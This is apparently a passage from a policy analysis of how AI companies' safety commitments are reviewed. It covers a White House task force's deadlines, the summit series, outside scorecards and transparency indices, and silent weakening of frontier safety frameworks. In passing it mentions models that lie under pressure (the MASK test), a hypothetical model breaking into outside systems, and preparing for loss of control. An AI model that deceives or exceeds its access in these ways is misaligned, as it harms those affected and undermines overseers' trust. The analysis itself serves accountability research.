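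Two weeks later the administration made a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responsible for the accord. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and began a 120-day term, as Gold reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026). It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk, one of them "model control and accountability". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force and leads a working group on the accord with the national cyber director, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Another task force leader, Emil Michael, is building a system through which companies will warn the government of breaches, hacks and other incidents. The leaders wrote that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrective action. According to the White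 House, they did not discuss any new laws or rules.

Incident reporting is separate from reviewing promises, but the same event can fall under both. If a model breaks into an outside system, the company has an incident to report and may also have broken the accord's promise about hacking. The task force would then learn of the possible violation from the company itself, which has an obvious interest in describing it favorably.

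On 3 December the task force met the six signatories, with SpaceX taking the place of xAI, which it now owns. They set the dates the accord had lacked, and the White House published them that evening, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

| Promise in September | Date set in December | Still without a date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on models | Announce a roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | Controls in full operation |
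| Internal team to check the controls | Form the team by 31 December 2026 | Its first check |
| Outside auditor to assess the controls | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 | The end of any audit |
| Independent board committee to oversee the work | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance | Any later review |

The deadlines make it easier to tell whether a company has acted on time. From 1 January, anyone who can find out that a company has not hired an auditor will be able to say it is late, which nobody could have said in October. But the deadlines apply to the early, easy steps. A company could meet them all before an auditor has finished any work or any control has stopped a model from doing anything. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that there is no deadline for fully implementing the safeguards and no clear penalty for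 missing the existing deadlines.

The wording also leaves room for argument. The companies are to monitor their models "around critical areas", but nobody has fully defined those areas, according to *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. The same report describes the board committee as a firm promise for 31 January. In the White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies only "will aim to" have such a committee meet by then. If a company's committee first meets in March, the company will have broken the promise as 凤凰网 reported it but may still have kept to the White House wording.

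The committee is also the only body with a date for judging compliance, and it is part of the company it will judge. An independent director can ask hard questions and see internal records that outside scorers don't see. But the published terms do not require the committee to release its findings, so a critical report could go unpublished. The outside auditor could give a second opinion, depending on how independent it is and whether it has started work by the end of January.

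If the task force's 120 days run from the October meeting, they end on about 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the board committees are due to meet. That leaves time for officials to ask each company what its committee found and publish the answers. If they do, the accord will have a government asking named companies about specific promises on a fixed date, which no AI summit has had. Officials could also let the task force lapse, and then nobody would check whether the companies met their deadlines.

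### Did the regular rhythm create accountability?

Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for the summits as a form of review in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo from Oxford University's Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They argued that meeting regularly without a formal structure had created "a rhythm that keeps stakeholders accountable". Their main example was the Seoul promise to present frameworks in Paris. They also credited the summits with strengthening safety teams inside AI companies and prompting governments to set up safety institutes.

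Velasco and colleagues wrote most of this before the Paris summit, when the Seoul promise had not yet fallen due. Only one interval between summits had passed by then, from Bletchley to Seoul, and the promise about government testing had not gone well during it. Their example therefore shows one summit setting a deadline for the next, but could not yet show what the next summit would do about companies that missed that deadline. They drew on a workshop with organisers of the earlier summits, who knew the events firsthand but had reason to think well of them.

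The claim has held up on timing. The cluster of frameworks in February 2025 is what regular meetings should produce, and the memo had predicted something like it. But "accountable" also suggests that someone asks for an explanation when a company fails, and the closing documents from Paris and New Delhi contain no such request.

The summits were also held at irregular intervals. Seoul came about six and a half months after Bletchley, Paris almost nine months after Seoul, and New Delhi a year after Paris. The name changed each time, from the AI Safety Summit to the AI Seoul Summit, the AI Action Summit and the AI Impact Summit, and so did the subject. France added tracks on the future of work and on innovation and culture, and India put more weight on access and development. These are reasonable subjects, but each took time and political attention away from earlier promises about dangerous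 models.

The signatories also changed between meetings. China signed the Bletchley declaration but not the Seoul ministers' statement, then signed in Paris, where the United States and Britain did not. The companies that signed in Seoul were not parties to the Paris statement. A government has little reason to ask about a promise it had no part in, and it is poorly placed to ask if it has declined to sign the latest statement. A new host could look good by announcing something, but listing the unkept promises from the previous summit would have embarrassed its guests and gained it very little.

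Velasco and colleagues anticipated much of this. They called the series "an improvised sequence of summits" and warned that later hosts might know less about AI safety than the first ones. They wanted a small permanent staff to preserve institutional memory, a group made up of the past, present and next hosts, and an agenda planned several years ahead. They also wanted smaller technical and ministerial meetings between the annual summits, partly "to track progress on prior summit commitments". By recommending this, they implicitly conceded that nobody yet had the job. Their remedy would have given the summits what the American task force has, a few named officials who return to the same companies about the same text.

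Tracing a promise from one meeting to the next cannot show what companies would have done without the summits. The frameworks published in the eight days before the Paris summit show that its date affected when companies published, but Meta or Microsoft might have published one a few months later anyway. The European Union was drafting its code of practice that same winter, and large developers could already see that it would probably require something similar. But Velasco and colleagues point out that the drafters of the European code built on the summit commitments, so a framework written to meet the code may still be partly a result of the commitments made in Seoul.

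Comparing signatories with other developers doesn't show whether the Seoul commitments led companies to publish frameworks. All twelve companies on METR's list of published frameworks had joined the commitments, ten at the summit and Magic and Nvidia later, while DeepSeek had neither joined nor published a framework. But companies chose whether to sign, and those that already took severe risks seriously were presumably more willing to do so. These companies might have published frameworks without being asked, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did.

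Evidence from inside the companies would help more. A dated draft, or an email in which a manager demands a finished text because the Paris summit is three weeks away, would show whether the deadline led the company to write the framework or only to finish it sooner. Former employees may be able to supply some of this evidence. The December deadlines will raise the same problem, because a company that was already negotiating with an auditor in September can announce the contract by the end of December and credit the accord.

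## Outside scoring of company compliance

When AI companies made eight safety commitments to the White House in 2023, the government created no way to monitor whether they kept them. Wang and colleagues later did some of that monitoring by scoring all 16 signatories on what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Seven companies had signed in July 2023, eight more in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024.

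| Commitment | Yes-or-no indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Attack their own models to find weaknesses ("red-teaming") | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 3 | 17% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and safety tests | 7 | 64% |
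| Research AI's risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

### From a promise to a score

The White House text does not define what would count as keeping any of these promises. Wang and colleagues therefore took 30 phrases from it word for word, turned each into a yes-or-no indicator and wrote down what evidence would count as a yes. Two of them independently scored every company on every indicator, agreeing 76 per cent of the time, and the whole team then discussed the disagreements. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreements partly to the wording of the promises.

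The seventh commitment shows the difficulty. Companies committed "generally" to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing AI safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children. Almost any company could claim to have done all four. Suppose Halden, the invented developer, had signed.

| Indicator | What earns a point | What Halden has done | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empower trust and safety teams | Naming such a team and showing that it has the resources or authority to deal with risks | Names a team but gives neither its size nor its powers | 0 |
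| Advance AI safety research | Producing research or tools for safeguards and safety tests | Has published two papers on testing models for hacking skills | 1 |
| Advance privacy | Reducing the privacy risks of what users type or of the data the company stores | Deletes users' conversations after 30 days but has never said so publicly | 0 |
| Protect children | Working with child-protection groups against abuse material; paying for outside research is not enough | Has a public partnership with Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit | 1 |

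Halden scores 50 per cent on the commitment. If it published one paragraph about deleting conversations, it would score 75 per cent, without treating anyone's data differently. A score can also be too high, because Wang and colleagues did not deduct points for conduct that worked against a promise. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with Thorn and a similar group, though they noted that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

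Only Google and Inflection earned the point for having a trust and safety team. OpenAI had set up a Safety and Security Committee, but the scorers found no mention of a trust and safety team, so they gave the company a zero.

### What the scores can support

Companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple scored lowest, with 13 per cent, though it had signed less than six months before the cut-off date. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

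Some averages depend heavily on how the scorers treated commitments that did not apply. Companies that make no audio or image models got a full score for marking AI-generated content. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84 per cent, which is still the best result on any commitment. The 17 per cent average for protecting model weights counts Palantir, a data-analysis company, as a zero. But Wang and colleagues gave Palantir a full score in their detailed tables because, as far as they knew, it did not develop frontier models. Using that score raises the average to 23 per cent.

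A zero for lack of public evidence does not prove a breach, because only one of the eight commitments, public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company might guard its weights well but say nothing about it to avoid helping thieves. Meta's zero is especially hard to interpret because the commitment covers only unreleased weights, and Meta lets anyone download those of its flagship model. The 17 per cent therefore measures how much companies disclose about their security, which may be better or worse than the score suggests.

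The public reporting commitment comes closer to passing the surfacing test, because failing to publish a document can itself be a breach. The signatories promised to publish the safety evaluations they carried out, but for their flagship models, 11 of the 16 had published none that met the scorers' standard. A company could still have a defence, because the commitments covered only some models. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and the September version covered only models more powerful than the company's own best. Wang and colleagues scored Microsoft on Phi-4, a small model, and Microsoft could argue that the promise never applied to that model.

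### Why Frontier Model Forum members came first

The six highest scores went to the six companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most capable models. They averaged 74 per cent, against 41 per cent for the other ten. The Forum publishes technical guidance intended partly to help companies meet their commitments, so membership may have helped them score higher, though the scores can't show that it did.

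Forum membership itself earned companies some points. The scorers accepted it as evidence for two indicators: whether a company shared non-public safety information with other companies, and whether it belonged to a body that shares information about risks. Those two indicators are worth about 7 percentage points, a fifth of the gap between members and other companies.

The members also differed from the other companies before they joined. Some are among the world's richest technology companies and can afford staff to write safety policies and technical reports. All six were among the first seven signatories, and Wang and colleagues suspect that this group's business already fitted the commitments better. The seventh, Inflection, never joined the Forum and scored only 37 per cent, but it is a poor comparison because it lost most of its staff.

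Wang and colleagues scored every company once. Scoring Amazon and Meta just before they joined in May 2024 and again a year later, alongside similar companies that stayed out, would have given better evidence of how membership affects companies.

### Grading the promises themselves

Scoring a company's compliance is only as useful as the commitments it is scored against. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded the text of 12 companies' safety frameworks. They used 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

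Cohere would score 8 per cent even if it did everything its framework requires. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a field much younger than aviation. To see how much was already possible, they took the best score any company achieved on each criterion. A company that copied all those practices would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap was widest on governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The best existing practices there would score 75 per cent, against a median of 20. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit, a long-established practice.

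Most of the frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. Suppose a framework says that the company may consider delaying a release if a model passes a danger threshold. If a model passes the threshold and the company releases it on schedule without ever discussing a delay, the company has still kept its promise, because the framework says only that it may consider one. Even an auditor with full access to the company could not find a breach.

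If the company had instead committed in its framework not to release the model until an outside tester confirmed that its safeguards worked, the same auditor could determine whether it had complied by comparing the confirmation date with the release date.

Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies promise to develop safeguards later without specifying them, so nobody can judge in advance whether the safeguards would be adequate. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, so the standard can fall for everyone if one company lowers it. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept.

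Vague wording now has legal consequences too. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. Since it remains unclear what counts as a violation, a cautious lawyer might well advise a company to promise less.

### The AI Safety Index, from winter to summer

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index comes closer to a recurring review than a single round of scoring, which can't show whether anybody corrected anything. The institute publishes the Index about twice a year and keeps most indicators the same. These are the overall grades from the two latest editions.

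| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F |

Four companies got worse grades and only Meta got a better one. Changes to the index may explain some of this. The Future of Life Institute kept 35 indicators and added two, on how companies respond to serious incidents and on military use of their models. Both fall under current harms, one of six areas that the panel grades. xAI received an F in that area, but it also received an F in governance and in preparing for catastrophic loss of control, where the indicators had not changed, so the new indicators are unlikely to explain all of its fall. Mistral's F does not show a change in conduct, because the institute had not graded the company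 before.

The grades also depend on the judgement of the panel's experts, who decide how much weight to give each piece of evidence. The experts may reasonably expect more of a company as its models become more dangerous, so a company's grade could fall even if its practices don't change.

An unchanged grade can also hide a change. Anthropic kept its C+ even though the institute criticised it for retreating from its pledge to pause and told it to reverse course. Better work in other areas can offset a weaker promise in an overall grade, so for the strength test, the written findings are far more useful than the letter grade.

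The institute credited Meta with a more detailed safety framework and with paying outsiders to find flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. Meta's earlier D may have prompted these changes. But the institute noted that five companies, including Meta, had published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached, so Meta would have needed to do some of this work anyway. Meta also answered the institute's survey, which xAI did not. Answering gives the graders evidence they could not find elsewhere and is itself one of the indicators they grade.

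The summer edition gives each company specific recommendations, which could make the next edition a better test of whether companies correct problems. For example, the institute told OpenAI to stop its leaders from overruling the company's Safety Advisory Group, and to assess a new model's risks before, rather than after, its staff use it widely. If the institute specifically addresses those two points in the next edition, readers will learn more than they would from another C grade.

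### Three years of transparency scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has a longer record. Foundation models are large, general-purpose models that companies build products on. Since 2023, academic researchers in the United States have scored the developers of these models each year on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose, from the sources of their training data to their rules for users. Most of the companies never promised to disclose all this, but the index shows how they respond to repeated requests from the same people.

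The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The researchers scored six companies every time.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Average of these six | 36 | 54 | 43 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

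In the first year the researchers searched for public information themselves. Rishi Bommasani, one of the project's leaders, told Fortune (2023) that companies were even more secretive about data and computing power than his team had expected. In the second year the researchers kept the same 100 indicators but asked the companies to write reports about themselves, and published them. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The change of method therefore accounts for much of the rise in scores, but the rise was still real because the public gained new information.

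Much of the fall in 2025 came from a change in which companies the researchers scored. They added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged 22, and several of the previous year's companies dropped out, including the one with the top score. Among the nine companies in both editions, the average fell by 6 points, from 55 in 2024 to 49 in 2025, while the published average fell by 17.

The indicators changed too. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) kept only nine of the 100 as they were, adapted 36 others and added 55 new ones. Some became stricter. A company could once earn a point by saying its model was capable of "text generation", but now it must list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. Others became easier. A company now has to name only the five largest sources of a given kind of data, not all of them, and it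 can earn a point by explaining that it lacks some information and naming the supplier that has it. With so many changes in both directions, the 6-point fall is weak evidence of whether these companies in general became more secretive.

Some individual results are more convincing. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. All nine companies faced the same new indicators, and the median change was a loss of 6 points, so the new indicators alone are unlikely to explain losses of 29 and 37. Another partial explanation for Mistral's loss is that the researchers had switched from a model whose weights anyone could download to one that Mistral keeps private, and companies tend to disclose less about private models.

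The best evidence of a real decline is the drop in companies' participation, which doesn't depend on the indicators. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74 per cent of the companies that the researchers contacted agreed to write a report in 2024, but only 30 per cent did in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral wrote reports in 2024 but not in 2025. The researchers wrote reports for them from public sources, so refusing did not keep them out of the index, but it meant that nobody inside either company was looking for the missing information.

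### What companies did after a poor grade

AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, is the clearest case of a company that changed after a low score. It scored 25 in 2023. The company published its first model card while the researchers were preparing the next edition, in which its score tripled. The researchers were in contact with the company at the time and attributed the model card to their work, so this is unusually good evidence that the review itself prompted the change.

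It is less certain that embarrassment was the reason. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, also made significant changes to its model card during the 2024 scoring, but the researchers had not scored it in 2023, so it had no earlier poor grade to be embarrassed about. Both companies had a list of specific questions and someone waiting for the answers. That fits the managerial theory of Chayes and Chayes at least as well as it fits a theory based on shame.

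Some of the improvement did not last. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used to train its model, and the resulting carbon emissions. In 2025 it disclosed none of these, a reversal that a scorer who looked only at the first two editions would have missed.

Another case is model weight security, the commitment on which the White House signatories did worst. Wang and colleagues found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing adequate about how they protected their weights. A year later, Wan and colleagues found that 8 of 13 companies described their security measures, and reported that their own index had led some of these companies to do so. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the companies and the standards were different. They also cover only what companies disclosed, and publishing a description of security measures does not itself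 change how hard the weights are to steal.

The same limit applies to the whole index, since it scores disclosure. It can show that a company released a document, and the document may help a customer or a regulator ask better questions. The index has no indicators for whether the company then ran better tests or delayed a risky model.

Larger developers seem to have aimed for the middle of the ranking. The five Forum members in the 2025 index ranked between fourth and ninth of 13, with scores from 31 to 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, publicity mostly works on companies near the bottom, and it does not always work even there. xAI and Midjourney tied for last place with scores of 14 and had not written reports.

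### Companies' objections

Ten of the companies that Wan and colleagues approached for the 2025 index did not take part and do not appear in it. Seven of them declined. One said it did not consider itself an AI developer, another said its team was too busy, and a third argued that this kind of transparency is inappropriate for a company that sells mainly to other businesses. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which counts against the third company's argument. Their customers take on some of the risk of using a model and may want to know more about it.

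The objection about workload is stronger. The index has 100 indicators, and companies get about four weeks to write their reports. Companies that wrote one in 2025 averaged 54, while those that did not averaged 25. Companies could also dispute their first scores, and those scores rose by almost 10 points on average as a result. Some of the gain came from new disclosures and some from pointing out information the scorers had missed. This work is easier for a company with a large policy department than for a start-up, but money alone does not guarantee a high score, since IBM scored 95 and Meta scored 31.

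Security is the most serious reason for withholding information, since a detailed account of a company's defences could help someone get past them. But the scorers ask for much less detail than that. Anthropic and Google both published enough about how they protect their model weights to earn the point, even though they cite security as a reason for withholding some other information.

Companies have also disagreed with scorers about what a promise means. At least eight of the White House signatories published their own accounts of what they had done, and Wang and colleagues rejected some of the claims in them. Meta said it had shared information about risks by publishing material on its models' abilities and limits, but the scorers counted only information that went beyond what was already public. Salesforce pointed to its programme that rewards people for finding security flaws, but had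 not specified that it covered the company's AI systems.

The scorers have a stronger case than Salesforce, because the White House text specifically mentions AI systems. Meta's reading is easier to defend than Salesforce's, because the companies promised to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments", and the text does not specify that the information must be private. Wang and colleagues had to choose an interpretation to score any company, and theirs is sensible, but Meta never agreed to it.

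A company's rank can also change sharply with the scorecard. OpenAI came first among the White House signatories with 83 per cent, then got 35 out of 100 for transparency. IBM got 53 per cent on the White House commitments and 95 for transparency. The scores are compatible because one set of researchers looked for evidence that companies had kept particular promises, and the other looked for disclosures that most companies had never promised to make. But a company can easily respond to a bad grade on one scorecard by citing the other.

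## How company commitments change between reviews

In its February 2025 safety framework, Microsoft promised to discuss how to improve the framework every six months. The February 2026 version changed this to at least every twelve months. If Microsoft held only one discussion in a year, it would break the old promise but keep the new one, and a reviewer who read only the current text would find it compliant. Microsoft's changelog lists the change only as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", which doesn't show whether the discussions became more or less frequent.

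Louis Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute measured how often companies revise their promises in this way. For *Silent Revision*, published in September 2026, Zhu collected the public versions of all twelve companies' safety frameworks and compared successive versions one commitment at a time. Only seven of the companies had issued more than one version. Zhu traced 710 commitment instances across twelve pairs of versions, counting a commitment once for each pair in which it appeared.

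### What counts as a silent change

Zhu defines a change as material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strongly the company binds itself, what the company will disclose, or what it must do after a given test result. Replacing "will" with "may" is therefore material, while renumbering a section is not. Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" is material because the list defines what the company promised to cover, but dropping one from a list that begins with "for example" is not.

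Zhu then examined what someone would learn about each change by reading only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement. Suppose Halden, the invented developer, makes 20 material changes to its framework.

| Category | What a reader of the account would learn | Example from Halden | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | That this commitment changed, and in which direction | Drops its yearly outside audit and writes that it has ended outside audits | 8 |
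| Partly announced | Which commitment or group of commitments changed, but not how | Lets models become more capable before they need extra security, and writes that it has "updated our thresholds" | 6 |
| Silent | Nothing about the change | Stops promising to report dangerous test results to the government and does not mention it | 6 |

The strict rate counts partly announced changes as silent:

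strict rate = (partly announced + silent) ÷ all material changes = (6 + 6) ÷ 20 = 60%

The lenient rate counts only the changes that the company did not mention at all:

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes = 6 ÷ 20 = 30%

The strict rate matters more to a customer or journalist who relies on Halden's account. A researcher who compares the two texts wherever Halden mentions a change would miss only the last six changes.

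### What the study found

Companies had published an account for eight of the twelve pairs. The other four pairs all came from xAI. In the eight pairs with an account, Zhu found 392 material changes. Companies had fully announced 140 of them, partly announced 134 and not announced 118. The strict rate, which counts every change that was not fully announced, was therefore 64 per cent. The lenient rate, which counts only changes that were not announced at all, was 30 per cent.

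| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta, April 2026 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Naver, July 2026 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

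Longer accounts were not much more informative. Companies that listed more separate items tended to have lower strict rates, but eight revisions are too few to be confident about that.

Some changes removed a number that outsiders could have used. Google DeepMind had defined one danger level as AI progress speeding up substantially, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate. In September 2025 it replaced this with a comparison to "historical rates" and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing. Its 2025 revision kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned this. Meta was much more open about a serious weakening, writing in its changelog that its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy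 with mitigations".

A company can also change the text of its commitments without issuing a new version. In March 2025 Meta replaced the file containing its framework but kept the same version number. The new text no longer covered models that merely matched the most capable existing ones. A reviewer who had not saved the old file could easily have missed the change.

Across all twelve pairs, companies weakened or removed a commitment, or moved it to another document, in 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments (75 per cent). That figure leaves out 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision, so it does not show that the frameworks became weaker overall. A few of the new commitments may matter more than many of those that were weakened, removed or moved.

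Companies were also less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict measure, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent, against 52 per cent of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33 and 30 per cent. Companies were about as likely to mention a weakened commitment as a strengthened one, but less likely to make clear which way it had changed. Zhu thinks the strict result fits decoupling, which Meyer and Rowan described as a gap between formal structure and daily practice, because an organisation that wants to impress outsiders will advertise what it adds and say less about what it loosens. Careless drafting could also produce this pattern, and Zhu does not infer a motive.

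The figures depend heavily on one person's judgement. Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases, and no other person coded the changes independently. Language models worked with Zhu on the first round of coding and did all the later checks. All of the models were versions of Claude, made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study. Two of the models that checked a sample agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material. They scored only about 0.6 on whether a company had announced a change, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667.

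The strict rate seems much more reliable than the lenient one. After Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the strict rate fell from 67 to 64 per cent and the lenient rate from 53 to 30 per cent. The distinctions between categories can be fine. For example, Zhu moved Anthropic's dropped promise about deleting model weights from "partly announced" to "announced".

The rates would also have been different, at 49 and 20 per cent, if Zhu had counted changed sections instead of changed commitments. The pooled rates leave out five Anthropic revisions for which the company published a redline (a copy with every edit marked), so Anthropic's full record is better than its two rows in the table suggest.

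### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic announced the best-known change in the study. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, the company promised to pause training or delay deployment whenever its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to follow its safety procedures, except in extreme emergencies, such as when a reckless rival was close to causing a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic then broadened this exception. In the second version, the company said it might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protections.

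Anthropic also softened the promise itself in that October 2024 version. If it could not put the required safeguards in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Zhu counts this as a silent weakening. In the changelog, Anthropic wrote that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It still promised to pause training in some cases where security was not ready.

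Anthropic removed that promise in version 3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Many of the most demanding safeguards are now recommendations, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. It still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is while it has a clear lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that their model is safe and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions. Neither situation covers a close race against less careful rivals, when a pause would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage.

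The company kept its existing safeguards and added regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals. It will grade its own progress on the roadmap, but the goals are not "hard commitments".

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but they had not. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. One company alone might be unable to build some of the safeguards for more capable models. In the policy itself, Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

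Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher danger lines could have forced the company to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that this created enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed the line. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted to remove the incentive.

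Karnofsky also credited the old policy with helping Anthropic make its models harder to trick into assisting with chemical and biological weapons. This took work from many departments, and he believes the company would not have got as far without something very like the policy. His account is direct testimony that a published promise changed a company's conduct, but he is not a neutral witness because he helped invent this kind of policy.

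Critics objected more to how Anthropic had presented the original promise than to revising the policy. In the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's post, one commenter reported that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. A third wrote that people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky replied that people should expect a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically, and that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. But he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

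Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought it better to drop the promise openly than to keep it and use the exception, and they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without becoming more transparent in return. Chris Painter, METR's director, liked the new reporting but warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*. Without a fixed line, a company can keep justifying small steps and never reach a point where it has to stop.

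Anthropic announced only 28 of the 86 material changes in this well-publicised revision, partly announced 31 and did not mention 27. One of the unmentioned changes ended a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. In version 3, Anthropic promises to record the differences from the previous version in its changelog whenever it updates the policy. But the changelog entry for version 3 lists no differences. It describes the update as "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to the announcement.

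### xAI's unexplained revisions

xAI revised its framework four times between February 2025 and June 2026, and Zhu found no public account of any of the revisions. Both rates measure how well a company's account matches its changes, so a company with no account has no rate at all. xAI therefore escapes a bad score by publishing nothing. The number of changes is more informative. Zhu counted 88 material changes in the four revisions: xAI weakened or removed 43 commitments, strengthened 23 and added 22.

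The most obvious losses were two numerical limits. In its August 2025 framework, xAI (2025) said it would release a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. xAI said it planned to add more such limits. In the June 2026 framework, xAI (2026) instead promises to apply "systemic risk acceptance criteria" with a margin of security, but does not give the criteria.

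Suppose a new xAI model lied in 60 per cent of its answers on MASK. Under the August 2025 framework, an outsider could have run the test and shown that xAI broke its promise by releasing the model. Under the June 2026 framework, xAI could decide the risk was acceptable, and the outsider would have no published limit to compare the result with. Stelling and colleagues point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that an explicit limit on risk also makes it easier to see when a company lowers its standards.

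Dropping the MASK limit may have made little difference to safety. A 2025 LessWrong post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, argued that the test has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophe from a misaligned model. The limit was also not very demanding, since it allowed a model to lie 49 per cent of the time. xAI may have dropped it for reasons like these, and it strengthened other parts of the framework. It now promises to carry out a full risk assessment at least once a year and to release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. The wording of the second promise is almost identical to a passage of the European code that a commenter quoted under the LessWrong post, so the code is a more likely cause than any public review.

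xAI did not explain its change, so readers cannot tell whether it had found a better test, thought the limit was pointless or expected its next model to fail. Anthropic gave reasons for its change, which readers could at least dispute.

### Learning and retreat

Karnofsky wants people to judge each change on its merits. He thinks it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, without making every change hard. That is sensible for promises about technology that does not exist yet. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full risk assessments from three months to six. It explained that the shorter interval had forced teams to test often instead of testing well. The written commitment became weaker, but a later reviewer could check the explanation by seeing whether the tests improved.

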